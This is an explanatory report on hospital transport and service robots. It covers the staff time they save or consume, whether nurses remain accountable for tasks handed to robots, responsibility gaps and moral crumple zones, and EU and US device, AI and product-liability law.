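The 57 minutes a day that nurses in the Chinese study spent on deliveries for 30 patients would be roughly seven trips of eight minutes each. That is almost exactly the break-even point for a robot that needs 30 minutes of attention a day, so a robot that served only one ward of this size would save almost no staff time. Sharing it between several wards would help a lot, because the fixed work would grow more slowly than the number of missions. However, Song and colleagues timed direct nursing and may have missed some of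 the longer walks off the ward.

The effect on ward nurses' time also depends on who made the deliveries before the robot. Suppose nurses do all the loading and unloading, which takes 72 of the 120 minutes, and the robot team does the rest. If nurses used to make the deliveries, they gain two hours. If porters made them, the nurses gain nothing and may lose up to 72 minutes, depending on how long they used to spend handing things to the porter. Nurses would describe the robot very differently in the two cases, even though the total for the hospital is the same.

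The example doesn't include remote operators' time because the supplier pays for it. The hospital presumably covers that expense through the rental fee, so a cost comparison would have to include it.

### What to measure on the ward

Each invented value corresponds to something a hospital can record in a few weeks of observation:

| Value in the example | Measurement that would replace it |
|---|---|
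| 8 minutes per delivery without the robot | Shadow the people who carry items before the robot arrives, and note how many items they take at once |
| 3 minutes per robot mission | Time staff at both ends, including the walk to the robot and any wait for it |
| 1 mission in 20 goes wrong | Combine the task log with staff's own notes of when they helped |
| 15 minutes per problem | Time everyone involved, including the nurse who phones the pharmacy |
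| 30 minutes of fixed work | Have the robot team record its inspections, cleaning and end-of-shift checks |
| 24 missions | Count only missions that pass a completion check |

Staff time per item depends on how many items are carried at once, which is easy to overlook. A porter who takes six specimens to the laboratory on one walk spends less than two minutes on each. If a robot makes six separate missions instead, it will almost certainly take more staff time than it saves.

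For the scheduling model, Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi suggest similar sources. A hospital could estimate the relief *α* from the nursing time that each completed robot task replaces. It could estimate the supervision share *d* by observing staff or from the robot's records of when people stepped in. Those records will probably be incomplete, since nurses don't file a report when they push a robot aside.

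Siwek and Świetlicka want hospitals to keep one record per physical delivery, with its contents, urgency, times and every time a person had to do something. Their simulation could then be tested against real events. The records would also show when help was needed. Ten one-minute interruptions may disturb a medicine round more than a single ten-minute repair, though both take ten minutes of staff time.

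The result also depends on when the hospital measures its staff's time. The robot will seem to need very little help while the supplier's helper is still accompanying it, and too much just after the helper leaves, because staff will still be learning. A hospital should probably measure once before the robot arrives and again a few months after the helper has gone. Both measurements should include night shifts, when fewer people are on duty and each call to a stuck robot takes away a larger share of the staff.

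## Is a nurse accountable for a task given to a robot?

Accountability in nursing means having to answer for your own decisions and actions against a professional standard. When a nurse opens a robot's drawer with her badge, the system records her name. If the drawer held the wrong medicine and a patient came to harm, her manager would probably question her first, and a nursing regulator could later ask her to explain what she did. Accountability is separate from civil liability, which determines who compensates the patient, so a nurse can lose her licence even if the hospital pays.

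### How nurses give tasks to other people

A nurse who delegates a task to another person remains accountable for the decision to delegate it. The main American reference on delegation is the *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), by the American Nurses Association (ANA), which represents nurses, and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which brings together the state regulators that license them. State law takes precedence, and the guidelines apply where it has no relevant provision.

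The person who receives the task, called the delegatee, may be another nurse or an assistant. She must be competent to do the task and must accept it aloud. In the guidelines, "delegation" refers only to work outside the delegatee's usual role. An assistant who takes a urine sample to the laboratory as part of her normal job is carrying out an assignment, but the nurse must still make sure that the assistant does it completely and correctly.

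Before delegating, an American nurse goes through the "five rights":

- Right task: the hospital's policies or the delegatee's job description must cover it.
- Right circumstance: the patient must be stable, and if that changes the delegatee must tell the nurse.
- Right person: the delegatee must have the skills and knowledge for this task.
- Right directions and communication: the nurse gives specific instructions, and the delegatee can ask questions and must agree to do the task.
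- Right supervision and evaluation: the nurse monitors the work, stays available to step in, and evaluates the result.

The nurse can't delegate anything that requires nursing judgment, and if she doubts that delegating is appropriate, she should do the task herself. Afterwards she follows up with the delegatee and the patient, and makes sure someone has documented the work. Her employer must name a nurse leader to oversee delegation, write down which tasks nurses may delegate and to whom, provide training, and keep competency tests on file.

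Under the guidelines, the nurse keeps overall accountability for the patient, and the person given the task is fully responsible for it.

The British rules are shorter but similar. Under the 2018 edition of the Code of the Nursing and Midwifery Council, the UK's nursing regulator, nurses may delegate only tasks that are within the other person's competence. They must make sure that the person understands the instructions and has enough supervision and support, and confirm that the outcome meets the required standard. If that last duty applied to robots, a nurse who sent ten tubes of blood to the laboratory by robot would have to confirm that all ten arrived.

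### Can a robot accept a task?

Under these rules, a robot can't accept a delegated task. The American list of possible delegatees contains only people, and the British Code concerns tasks that nurses delegate to other people. A supplier could easily program a robot to say "I accept", but acceptance matters because a person can refuse, and is supposed to if they haven't had enough training or are uncomfortable with the task. A delivery robot may reject a mission because its battery is low, but it can't judge whether it ought to carry a particular medicine for a particular patient.

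The guidelines also forbid a delegatee to pass the task on to someone else. Something similar happens whenever a robot gets stuck and an operator in another city takes over, usually without the nurse knowing.

Hospitals use the word "delegate" for robots anyway. ChristianaCare, which runs Christiana Hospital in Delaware, planned to have more than 100 nurses help specify which tasks they could delegate to Moxi. The American Nurses Foundation funded the three-year pilot, which began in 2022, according to ChristianaCare's *Charting Nurse Led Innovation*. The foundation is the charitable arm of the ANA, whose guidelines don't allow the word to be used this way. The everyday sense probably did no harm, but a manager investigating an error could take it literally.

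Tietze and McBride (2020), in *Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice*, recommended policies on what nurses could appropriately delegate to a "nonhuman actor, the robot". The ANA published the paper and worked on it with Diligent, which makes the Moxi robot, so the association knew of the question by 2020.

If a robot isn't a delegatee, the obvious alternative is that it is equipment, like an infusion pump. The nurse's duties then look quite different:

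| | If the robot were a delegatee | If the robot is equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | The nurse judges whether the robot is competent for this task | The hospital approves the robot for certain uses, and the nurse keeps to them |
| Instructions | The nurse explains the task and the robot agrees to do it | The nurse enters the right destination and uses the right drawer |
| During the task | The nurse monitors it and stays available | The nurse acts on alarms and faults she can see, and others watch the fleet |
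| After the task | The nurse follows up every task and evaluates the result | The nurse makes the checks that hospital policy gives her |
| If it goes wrong | The nurse answers for delegating, and the robot for the act | The nurse answers for how she used it, the hospital for choosing and maintaining it, and the maker for its design |

The guidelines make the delegatee fully responsible for the task (bottom row). This is a problem if the robot is treated as the delegatee, because nobody can discipline or retrain a robot as they would an assistant. Its share of the responsibility has to go to the nurse, to somebody else, or to nobody.

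Treating transport robots as equipment works well. A nurse who gives a sample to a porter is relying on the hospital's transport service, and nobody expects her to vouch for the porter's route. The same should be true when a robot replaces the porter.

Comparing the robot to an assistant works less well as the robot takes over more of the care. Suppose a robot measures blood pressure at night and decides which patients to wake. An assistant taking the readings might notice that the man in bed 6 has turned grey and fetch the nurse, while the robot might record a normal blood pressure and move on. Deciding whom to wake also looks a lot like nursing judgment, which the nurse isn't allowed to delegate even to a person. Calling the robot equipment wouldn't solve that problem, so the hospital should leave the decision with the nurse.

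The guidelines leave delegation to the nurse's discretion. If the electronic health record sends the robot, as Diligent wants for some errands, the nurse hasn't made that decision, and it would be odd to hold her accountable for it.

### What nursing bodies have decided

American regulators only recently began to address emerging technologies in the NCSBN Model Act, a template that states can copy into their own nursing laws. Gerianne Babbo (2025), in *2025 NCSBN Annual Meeting Model Act and Rules Forum Video Transcript*, reported that her committee had created a new article on emerging technologies and that members had commented on how to incorporate AI.

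The text that NCSBN (2026) put to its members defines emerging technologies as innovations, or new uses of existing technology, that aim to improve nursing. A hospital robot fits that description, but the definition of a delegatee still covers only nurses and assistive personnel. On August 21, 2026, NCSBN (2026) announced that its members had adopted revisions to the Model Act. The revisions do not apply to a nurse until her state puts them into law.

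Under the revised text, a nurse who delegates a task remains accountable for its outcome, which is a heavier burden than being accountable only for the decision to delegate. That burden may be reasonable when she has chosen a colleague she knows, briefed them and stayed nearby. It would be much harder to justify for a robot that the hospital bought, that the supplier updates, and that has taken a lift to another floor, out of her sight.

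Pennic (2026), in *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, reported that the ANA wants AI in general to support nursing judgment and not replace it, with nurses as the final accountable decision-makers. That principle is clear enough when software recommends a dose and the nurse can reject it. It is less useful with a delivery robot, because the nurse may have nothing to decide when the wrong bag is already in the drawer.

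Illinois state representative Bob Morgan proposed a bill, *HB4804*, that would prohibit substituting AI for nursing services and keep AI decision support under a registered nurse's control. Whether a ban of this kind covered transport robots would depend on whether fetching a box of dressings counts as a nursing service. If it does, a hospital might have to stop using a robot for one of the least controversial jobs it could do.

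These statements set out what nurses must keep control of, but they don't divide the blame for a robot's mistake between the nurse, the hospital and the supplier. In *Opportunities, Challenges, and Future Directions for the Integration of Automation in Nursing*, Pepito, Acaso and colleagues (2025) reviewed 73 papers and found that unclear legal accountability was a prominent problem.

### What nurses say

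*Are nurses and patients willing to work with service robots in healthcare?* (El-Gazar, Abdelhafez and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 nurses from two public hospitals in Port Said, Egypt. Eleven were unsure how the hospital would divide roles between nurses and robots and who would answer for a robot's errors. One asked, "Who will be accountable if something goes wrong?" The paper summarises the doubt as whether the nurse or the robot would be responsible. That summary leaves out the hospital and the manufacturer, which make most of the decisions that determine how safe the robot is.

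Fourteen nurses also doubted that a robot could cope with critically ill patients, and nine feared for their jobs. In a separate survey of 306 nurses, willingness to accept robots at work averaged 2.65 out of 5. El-Gazar and colleagues don't state whether any of the nurses had worked with a robot. None of the 467 patients they surveyed had experience with one.

Tan, Chan and Taye (2026), in *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, interviewed 16 nurses on four general medical wards of a public hospital in Singapore. The hospital had held demonstrations and small trials of robots for jobs such as delivering supplies, but none of the nurses reported sustained hands-on use. All were women aged 21 to 32, and most had five years' experience or less, so they may not represent the views of a ward sister who has seen several technologies introduced and dropped.

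These nurses were cautiously positive but wanted human oversight. One said robots can malfunction and "we as humans should know how to override it and take over". Another said nurses would still need to check the robot because patient safety was at stake. They also wanted training during working hours, a gradual introduction, and technicians who would come quickly. One asked, "Will it be a helping hand or extra workload for us?" Tan and colleagues conclude that trust depends on how the hospital governs the robots as well as on nurses' attitudes. They recommend clear limits on the robot's tasks, rules for when to call for help, a procedure for breakdowns, and a named party responsible for maintenance.

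Both studies are small and mainly record what nurses expect, but the MultiCare nurses who stopped giving Moxi blood samples had worked with the robot. They made the kind of judgment that the five rights require of a nurse who delegates. They could do so only because they were free to deliver the samples another way.

### A signature without a check

The two best-known arguments about blame and autonomous machines are easier to assess with a case. This one is invented.

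At 7:10 pm, a robot brings a sealed pack of four bags of medicine to a ward. The nurse opens the drawer with her badge and takes out the pack. Just then, a patient across the corridor tries to climb out of bed. The robot won't leave until someone presses "received", so she presses it, puts the pack down and runs to the patient. One of the four bags belongs to another ward, and an antibiotic for her patient is missing. Nobody looks for it because the pharmacy's screen shows a completed delivery. She finds the mistake at 9 pm, when the dose is due, and a replacement arrives at 11 pm.

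She checked the bags at the bedside, so she didn't give anyone the wrong medicine. The harm was a two-hour delay, which her signature helped to cause.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she could foresee how it would behave and had some control over it.
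2. With an ordinary machine, the maker has that knowledge and control through the design, and the user has it by following the instructions.
3. A machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither the maker nor the user can fully predict or control it.
4. The machine can't bear responsibility itself.

Some harms therefore have no one responsible for them. Matthias called this a responsibility gap and thought we would have to either accept it or stop using such machines.

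The usual reply is an objection to the third step. People can foresee a kind of mistake without foreseeing the particular one, just as a dog's owner can know that it bites without knowing whom it will bite next. A hospital whose robots make an error in one mission in 200 can't know which delivery will go wrong tonight, but at 80 missions a day it should expect about 12 missions with errors a month, and it can decide what to do about them.

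A defender of Matthias could answer that this makes the hospital responsible for running a risk, not for the mistake itself. If the hospital tested the robot properly, kept it in repair and arranged sensible checks, an occasional error may be nobody's fault. That seems right to me about blame, but the patient still needs someone to explain what happened and stop it from happening again, and the hospital can owe her that even if it did nothing wrong.

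There is no responsibility gap in the invented case. A pharmacy worker put the wrong bag in the pack, and the robot drove where it was supposed to. It is foreseeable that a pack will sometimes contain the wrong bag and that a nurse will sometimes be in a hurry.

A responsibility gap becomes more plausible if a mobile manipulator packed the medicines itself, using a model that had learned from examples. It might have confused two similar bags after a software update, in a way no engineer predicted. Even then, the supplier would have known from testing that the arm sometimes picks the wrong object, and the hospital would have chosen to let it pack medicines without a second check. The gap would then cover only the single wrong grasp, which is no reason to blame the nurse.

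### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about almost the opposite. In work published in 2019, she argued that when a complex automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over it. She called this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers instead.

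One of her cases was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators acted on the panel's readings and received much of the blame. A robot's task log can mislead a nurse in much the same way if it shows "completed" only because a drawer opened.

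The nurse in the invented case could easily become a crumple zone. The supplier can show that its robot arrived on time, the pharmacy can show that it sent four bags, and the hospital can produce a policy that tells staff to check every delivery. The nurse's name is the only one on the receipt. These records are all accurate, but none mentions the patient who was climbing out of bed.

Elish's critics can reply that being the nearest person doesn't make someone innocent. The nurse controlled her own signature and had a professional duty to keep accurate records. If she had been at a quiet desk with a minute to spare, she should have looked in the pack. The crumple zone describes where blame tends to go, but we still have to find out whether she deserved any of it.

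The nurse's accountability depends partly on what she signed. She had taken the pack out of the drawer but had not checked its contents, and "Received" could mean either step. If the hospital never told staff which meaning applied, it can't fairly choose the stricter one after something has gone wrong. It could avoid the problem with two buttons, one for "taken out, not checked" and one for "checked", so that the pharmacy would know when a delivery still needed checking.

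With two buttons, busy nurses might press "not checked" every time and leave the pharmacy with a long list. But the hospital would at least learn how often its nurses have no time to check, which it could not learn from a single button.

### Should the nurse or the hospital answer for it?

There is a serious case for keeping the nurse accountable. She knows the patient, and she is often the last person who can stop a mistake before it does harm. Her professional duties stay the same when the hospital cuts its budget. Accountability also gives her some power, since a nurse who has to answer for using a robot has a good reason to refuse a bad one. If the hospital took all the responsibility, it might reasonably want to make the decisions too, and nurses would lose much of their say in what robots do on their wards.

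The case for placing the duty on the hospital is that it controls most of what went wrong. It bought the robot, wrote the receipt procedure and decided how many nurses would be on duty. It can also see that the same mistake happened on three other wards last month. Disciplining one nurse changes none of this, and the next nurse will face the same choice. Even experienced people miss the errors of machines that are usually right, so a safety plan that depends on constant vigilance is a poor one. Nurses who expect punishment are also likely to report fewer of the mistakes that the hospital needs to know about.

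The main danger in making the hospital responsible is that no specific person may be. The hospital could also meet its duty only on paper, by writing a policy that tells nurses to check everything. The delegation guidelines require the employer to name a nurse leader who oversees delegation. A hospital could likewise name someone to be responsible for robot deliveries, with the power to change the procedure or withdraw a robot.

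For transport, I think the hospital should be accountable for getting the right item to the ward, and the nurse for what she then does with it and for reporting honestly what she has checked. In the invented case, the hospital is accountable for the missing antibiotic. The nurse might reasonably have to explain why she didn't go back to the pack before nine, though a short explanation may be enough if the evening was bad enough.

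### What the nurse needs before she can fairly answer

A hospital that still wants its nurses to answer for checking robot deliveries has to make the check possible.

The nurse needs the authority to stop the robot, refuse a delivery and send an item another way. In the invented case, she should have been able to close the drawer and leave the pack for later without pressing anything. This authority is worth little if her manager counts refused deliveries against her, or if a remote operator can restart a robot that she stopped because it frightened a patient.

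The nurse also needs to know what should be in the drawer, who it is for, when it is due, and whether the robot has had trouble that day. If she signs for a sealed pack without a list of its contents, she can confirm only that she received it.

Hospitals can easily promise nurses time to check a robot's work and then forget to schedule it. If a ward receives 24 deliveries in a shift and each takes one minute to check properly, the rota has to include 24 minutes for checks. Richard Booth, a Canadian nursing researcher whom Tietze and McBride interviewed, warned that employers might use the time robots save to give each nurse more patients. If a hospital did this and still required every check, it would be relying on the same minutes for both the checks and the extra patients.

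Training should include stopping the robot by hand, opening a stuck drawer and recognising the mistakes the robot can't detect. The Singapore nurses wanted hands-on practice during working hours. Training also has to be repeated, because a nurse may go a year without pressing an emergency stop, and ANA and NCSBN warn that people become less competent at procedures they seldom perform.

If the ward can't provide one of these things, the hospital can give the check to someone else, such as a pharmacy technician who meets the robot on each ward. If nobody is free at night, a manager can decide that the ward will accept low-risk deliveries unchecked until morning. This is sometimes sensible, and the record should then show the manager's name next to the decision.

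## What does the law require, and who is liable when a robot causes harm?

A robot that takes patients' blood pressure has to meet medical device law, while one that carries dressings usually doesn't, even if both use the same wheeled base. Whether a robot counts as a medical device determines what the maker must prove before selling it, whether the hospital must keep its logs, and whether anyone has to report an accident. Liability law separately determines who pays an injured patient.

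### Medical device, machine or high-risk AI?

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a robot is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as monitoring a disease or compensating for a disability. A typical powered lift for patients who can't stand therefore qualifies, but a robot that carries supplies doesn't, even if those supplies include medicines. A hospital that straps a blood pressure cuff to a delivery robot may take on some of the maker's legal duties, because it has given the robot a purpose the maker never intended.

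A robot with moving parts is normally also a machine. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. A medical device that is also a machine must meet machine safety requirements wherever they are more specific than the medical ones.

Under the EU's AI Act, AI in a product is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if product law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. The definition now excludes software that only makes a robot quicker or more convenient, but includes software whose failure would endanger people. A program that picks the shortest route to the laboratory is therefore not a safety component, while one that has learned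 to recognise people in the robot's path probably is.

The table shows how this works out for typical robots. The maker's exact claims could change any row.

| Robot | Medical device? | Machine? | High-risk AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart that follows a floor strip by fixed rules | No | Yes | No, because it has no AI |
| Supply carrier that has learned to detect people | No | Yes | Possibly, but few of the AI Act's rules then apply |
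| Powered patient lift without AI | Usually | Yes | No |
| Robot that measures blood pressure and uses AI | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Robot that ranks emergency patients by urgency | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Talking tabletop device with no moving parts | No, if it only entertains | No | Usually not |

The robot that ranks emergency patients is high-risk because emergency triage is on the AI Act's separate list of sensitive uses. The list also includes software that monitors and evaluates workers, so a hospital should be careful about using a delivery system to score nurses on how fast they empty the drawers.

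Makers and authorities sometimes disagree about whether a product is a medical device. Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?* describes a draft parliamentary report from July 2026 that would let the European Commission settle such disputes for the whole EU. The draft would also require national authorities to have "substantiated evidence" before they challenge a product's status as a device. For now, a hospital should get the maker's classification in writing before it signs a contract.

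### What the AI Act asks of a hospital

The AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority a deployer, which here means the hospital. The duties of deployers of high-risk systems are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. For a hospital with a robot that measures patients, the main ones are:

- **Use:** follow the maker's instructions.
- **Oversight:** assign people who have the competence, training, authority and support to oversee the robot.
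- **Monitoring:** watch how the robot performs. If using it as instructed may put people at risk, stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities.
- **Serious incidents:** tell the maker immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.
- **Logs:** keep the automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the hospital controls them.
- **Staff:** inform affected workers and their representatives before the robot starts.

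IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that naming a role such as "ward manager" on an organisation chart is not enough to meet the oversight duty. It would look for a named reviewer, the decisions that person can take, what should make them step in, whom they call, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Having all of this in place is demanding for a ward at night, but a nurse needs it when a robot has just recorded an impossible blood pressure.

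VDE, a German technology association, explains that if a hospital can't reach the maker after a serious incident, it must go directly to the authority. The hospital therefore needs the authority's contact details as well as the supplier's helpline number.

The hospital's duty as deployer to keep logs covers only the logs it controls, and many suppliers store the robot's data on their own servers. The contract should therefore give the hospital a copy of the logs. The six-month minimum for keeping them is also short, since patients often have several years to sue.

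These duties don't apply yet. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028, and the rules for AI in the listed sensitive uses to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, recommends classifying a system first, since the date depends on the classification.

Many robots will be exempt for longer. If a maker has sold one unit of a model before the deadline, later units of that model are exempt too, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy a robot in 2029 and have none of these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. These may include systems in public hospitals, depending on how a country organises its hospitals. If a robot gets new software every few weeks, somebody will have to decide which update counts as a significant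 change.

### Why most delivery robots fall outside these duties

An annex to the AI Act lists product laws in two groups. High-risk AI in products covered by the first group, which includes medical devices, is subject to all the Act's duties for such systems. Only a few articles apply to the second group, not including Article 26. The Omnibus moved machinery from the first group to the second. A hospital whose supply robot is a machine and not a medical device therefore has no direct duty under the AI Act to assign trained overseers or keep the robot's logs, however dangerous a failure of the robot's AI might be.

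The guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* argues that the change moves the protection without removing it. This is true of the makers' duties. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add requirements to machinery law that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, logging, design for human oversight and incident reporting. Eurogip, a French workplace-risk body, expects that makers won't, in principle, need separate assessments under the two laws. But Article 26 isn't among the provisions to be carried over, so nothing in the Omnibus gives the hospital a matching duty to use the oversight features that the maker builds in.

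Other law fills part of this gap. Under EU workplace safety rules, employers must provide suitable equipment, maintain it and train the staff who use it. These rules are meant to protect workers, so they are more useful to a nurse pinned in a lift by a robot than to a patient whose antibiotic is missing. A hospital can also follow ISO's voluntary standard for organisations that operate service robots, or write the AI Act's duties into its own policy.

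The AI Act still requires deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the Omnibus made clear that they needn't guarantee any particular level. The exemption for machinery covers only high-risk AI, so the Act, read literally, requires a hospital to support training for a harmless route planner but not for software that stops the robot from hitting people. This is probably a drafting mistake, and a hospital would be unwise to rely on it.

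The Machinery Regulation requires machines that drive themselves to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine remotely and stop it, start it or move it somewhere safe. The machine must not operate when this function is inactive. It is unclear how this would apply to a robot that can finish a delivery without a network connection, as Diligent advertises for Moxi. The maker could argue that remote supervision isn't relevant because the robot can keep itself safe. A regulator could reply that the robot should stop where it is until someone can supervise it again, which might leave it blocking a corridor.

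Medical devices got less relief than machinery. When negotiators announced their provisional deal in May 2026, Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* described a full exemption from direct application for machinery and a more limited mechanism for devices. Under the final text, the Commission can limit some of the AI Act's requirements where device law already gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. It can't limit Article 26, so a hospital with a high-risk measuring robot should still expect that article's duties to begin in 2028.

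A separate reform of medical device law could change that. In December 2025, the Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework for AI in medical devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The committee also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations with the member states.

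TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that fewer independent tests and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from testing, but they also see faults that makers have missed. The committee wants oversight rules, and for hospitals that matters more than which law contains them. If the reform drops Article 26 for devices without replacing it, measuring robots will have the same gap in the rules as supply carriers.

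### The new Product Liability Directive

None of the rules described so far determines who compensates a patient. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that makers put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 rules continue to cover earlier products. A hospital may therefore have two identical robots under different liability rules because one arrived a few months later.

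Liability under the directive is strict, so the patient doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. She still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The directive treats software as a product, whether the robot's maker or another company supplies it. This settles an old argument about whether intangible software counts as a product. Makers also remain responsible for safety defects that arise after the sale if the cause is something they still control, such as an update, and they can be liable for failing to supply an update that the robot needed to stay safe. A supplier that updates its robots' software every month can therefore no longer defend itself just by showing that the robot was safe when it left the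 factory.

Patients rarely have access to a robot's logs, so the directive also lets the court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, if a patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. If the maker doesn't comply, the court must presume that the robot was defective. It must also presume a defect if the patient shows that the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

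Another presumption applies when proving the defect or its effect would be excessively difficult for technical or scientific reasons. The patient may then only have to show that it is likely, and the maker can try to rebut the presumption. Without this rule, a patient could lose because she couldn't afford an expert to examine a learned navigation model, though makers might reasonably complain that it exposes them to claims over faults they never caused.

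The directive helps patients sue a robot's maker, but not the hospital that uses it. A hospital that only uses a robot is liable under national rules on negligence or contract, which differ between countries. It could become liable as a maker if it substantially modified the robot, for example by fitting its own drawers. Liability is less clear for remote operators, because the software they use may count as part of the product, but an operator who carelessly restarts a robot looks more like an ordinary negligent employee of the supplier.

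The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property. It doesn't cover property used only for professional purposes, so a hospital that wants to recover the cost of a crushed infusion pump needs a contract that provides for it.

### Negligence and product claims in the United States

American liability law is mostly state law, so the details vary. A patient who sues for negligence has to show that the hospital or nurse owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it, and harmed her as a result. Hospitals are generally liable for the negligence of nurses they employ. In many states, a hospital can also be negligent itself, for instance if it bought an unsuitable robot, skipped maintenance or put too few people on the night shift.

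A court may treat the case as ordinary negligence, for example if a robot knocks over a visitor, or as medical malpractice, for example if a patient misses an antibiotic. Malpractice cases usually require an expert witness on what a competent nurse or hospital would have done, and some states limit the damages. There seem to be no published procedures for handing over a robot's unfinished deliveries at the end of a shift, so experts may disagree about what competent practice is.

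The patient can argue against the maker that this particular robot had a manufacturing fault, that the design was unsafe, or that the warnings were inadequate. For a design claim, many states require her to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as one with a sensor that checks whether the drawer is empty, would have reduced the risk. These claims rarely succeed against a hospital because courts usually treat it as a provider of care, not a seller of equipment. American courts have no general equivalent of the EU's presumptions, but lawyers can demand a great deal of evidence from the other side before trial.

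If the robot injures a nurse, workers' compensation normally pays for her treatment and part of her wages. In exchange, she usually can't sue the hospital, but she can still sue the robot's maker. Robert Williams's family sued the maker of an automated storage system after one of its one-ton vehicles killed him at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979. By one account, he had climbed into the racks because the system was giving wrong figures for the parts on the shelves. In 1983 a jury ordered the maker to pay his family $10 million. A modern ward is very different from a 1979 factory, but staff who go to check a robot's false report can also walk into its path.

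Reporting duties also depend on how the robot is classified. Under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, a hospital that learns that a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death must tell both the FDA and the maker within ten working days. For a serious injury, it must tell the maker within the same period, or the FDA if it doesn't know who the maker is. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, but makers must report those that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. These rules don't apply to a supply carrier that isn't a medical device. Hospitals must separately report to the workplace safety regulator any accident that kills an employee or puts one in hospital.

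In Europe, too, the duty to report serious incidents falls mainly on the makers of medical devices. They have 15 days to report most incidents, and less time for deaths or serious threats to public health. The reform proposed in December 2025 would extend the deadline from 15 to 30 days for certain incidents, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. That would give makers more time to investigate, but another hospital with the same robot may hear about the problem two weeks later than it would now.

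### South Korea

South Korea, where Hallym's hospital in Anyang runs one of the largest known fleets of hospital robots, already has a presumption of defect in its product liability law. A court presumes that a product was defective if the injured person shows that they were using it normally, that the cause lay in something the maker controlled, and that such harm doesn't normally happen without a defect. If the maker knew of the defect and did nothing, and someone was seriously injured, the court can award up to three times the damage.

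The country has also allowed certified robots to use pavements since November 2023, and their operators must carry insurance. This is relevant to a robot like GAEMI, which carries medicines across a public road. Compulsory insurance seems sensible for indoor robots too, because an injured person would be compensated even if the supplier had closed.

### Why there are so few recorded accidents

The public record of harm by hospital transport robots consists largely of news reports. The most detailed accounts come from the MultiCare nurses in Washington state, including one of a Moxi wedging their colleague into the corner of a lift. The nurses spoke to a news organisation, not a court or regulator, and nobody has published an official investigation that could confirm or correct their accounts.

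A robot's classification affects how much we know about its accidents. Surgical robots are medical devices, so reports of their accidents go into a public FDA database. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues counted 10,624 reports there from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths. These figures don't show that surgical robots are more dangerous than delivery robots, or even that the robots caused the deaths. The FDA warns that reports can be incomplete or wrong and can't establish how often something happens. Even so, the database lets a hospital see when others have reported the same fault.

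Several things keep delivery robots out of such records. Staff may record a lost medicine in the hospital's own incident system as a late dose, without mentioning the robot. American law lets hospitals keep some safety reports confidential so that staff will report honestly. If a patient sues, the parties often settle on condition that neither side discusses the case. When the same fault occurs at several hospitals, the supplier may be the only organisation that knows, and it has a commercial reason not to publish that information.

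Pepito and colleagues list liability for medication errors among the legal issues in automating medication, and device malfunction among the legal issues in robotic lifting. Better records would help with both. A hospital can start by adding a box to its incident form for staff to tick if a robot was involved, and by reporting near misses to the supplier in writing.

### What to keep after an accident

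Evidence about a robot accident disappears quickly, mostly because people return to their normal work and the software keeps running. Once the patient is safe, someone should collect the evidence before anyone restarts or updates the robot.

| What to keep | What it can show | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Task log and remote operators' records | What the system reported, and whether a person took over | The supplier deletes old data |
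| Video from the robot and the corridor | Who opened the drawer and what they took | New recordings replace it |
| Software version and settings | What "complete" meant that night | An automatic update |
| Robot, drawer and item | A faulty lock or a wrong label | Staff clean the robot or throw the bag away |
| Lock, lift and scan records | Evidence from outside the robot | Different departments hold them |
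| Staff rota, patient numbers and calls | Whether anyone had time to check | Nobody thinks of saving them |
| Staff accounts | What people saw and expected | People talk it over and forget details |

Comparing the clocks is also useful. If the lift's clock is four minutes fast, the records may seem to show a nurse opening the drawer before the robot arrived.

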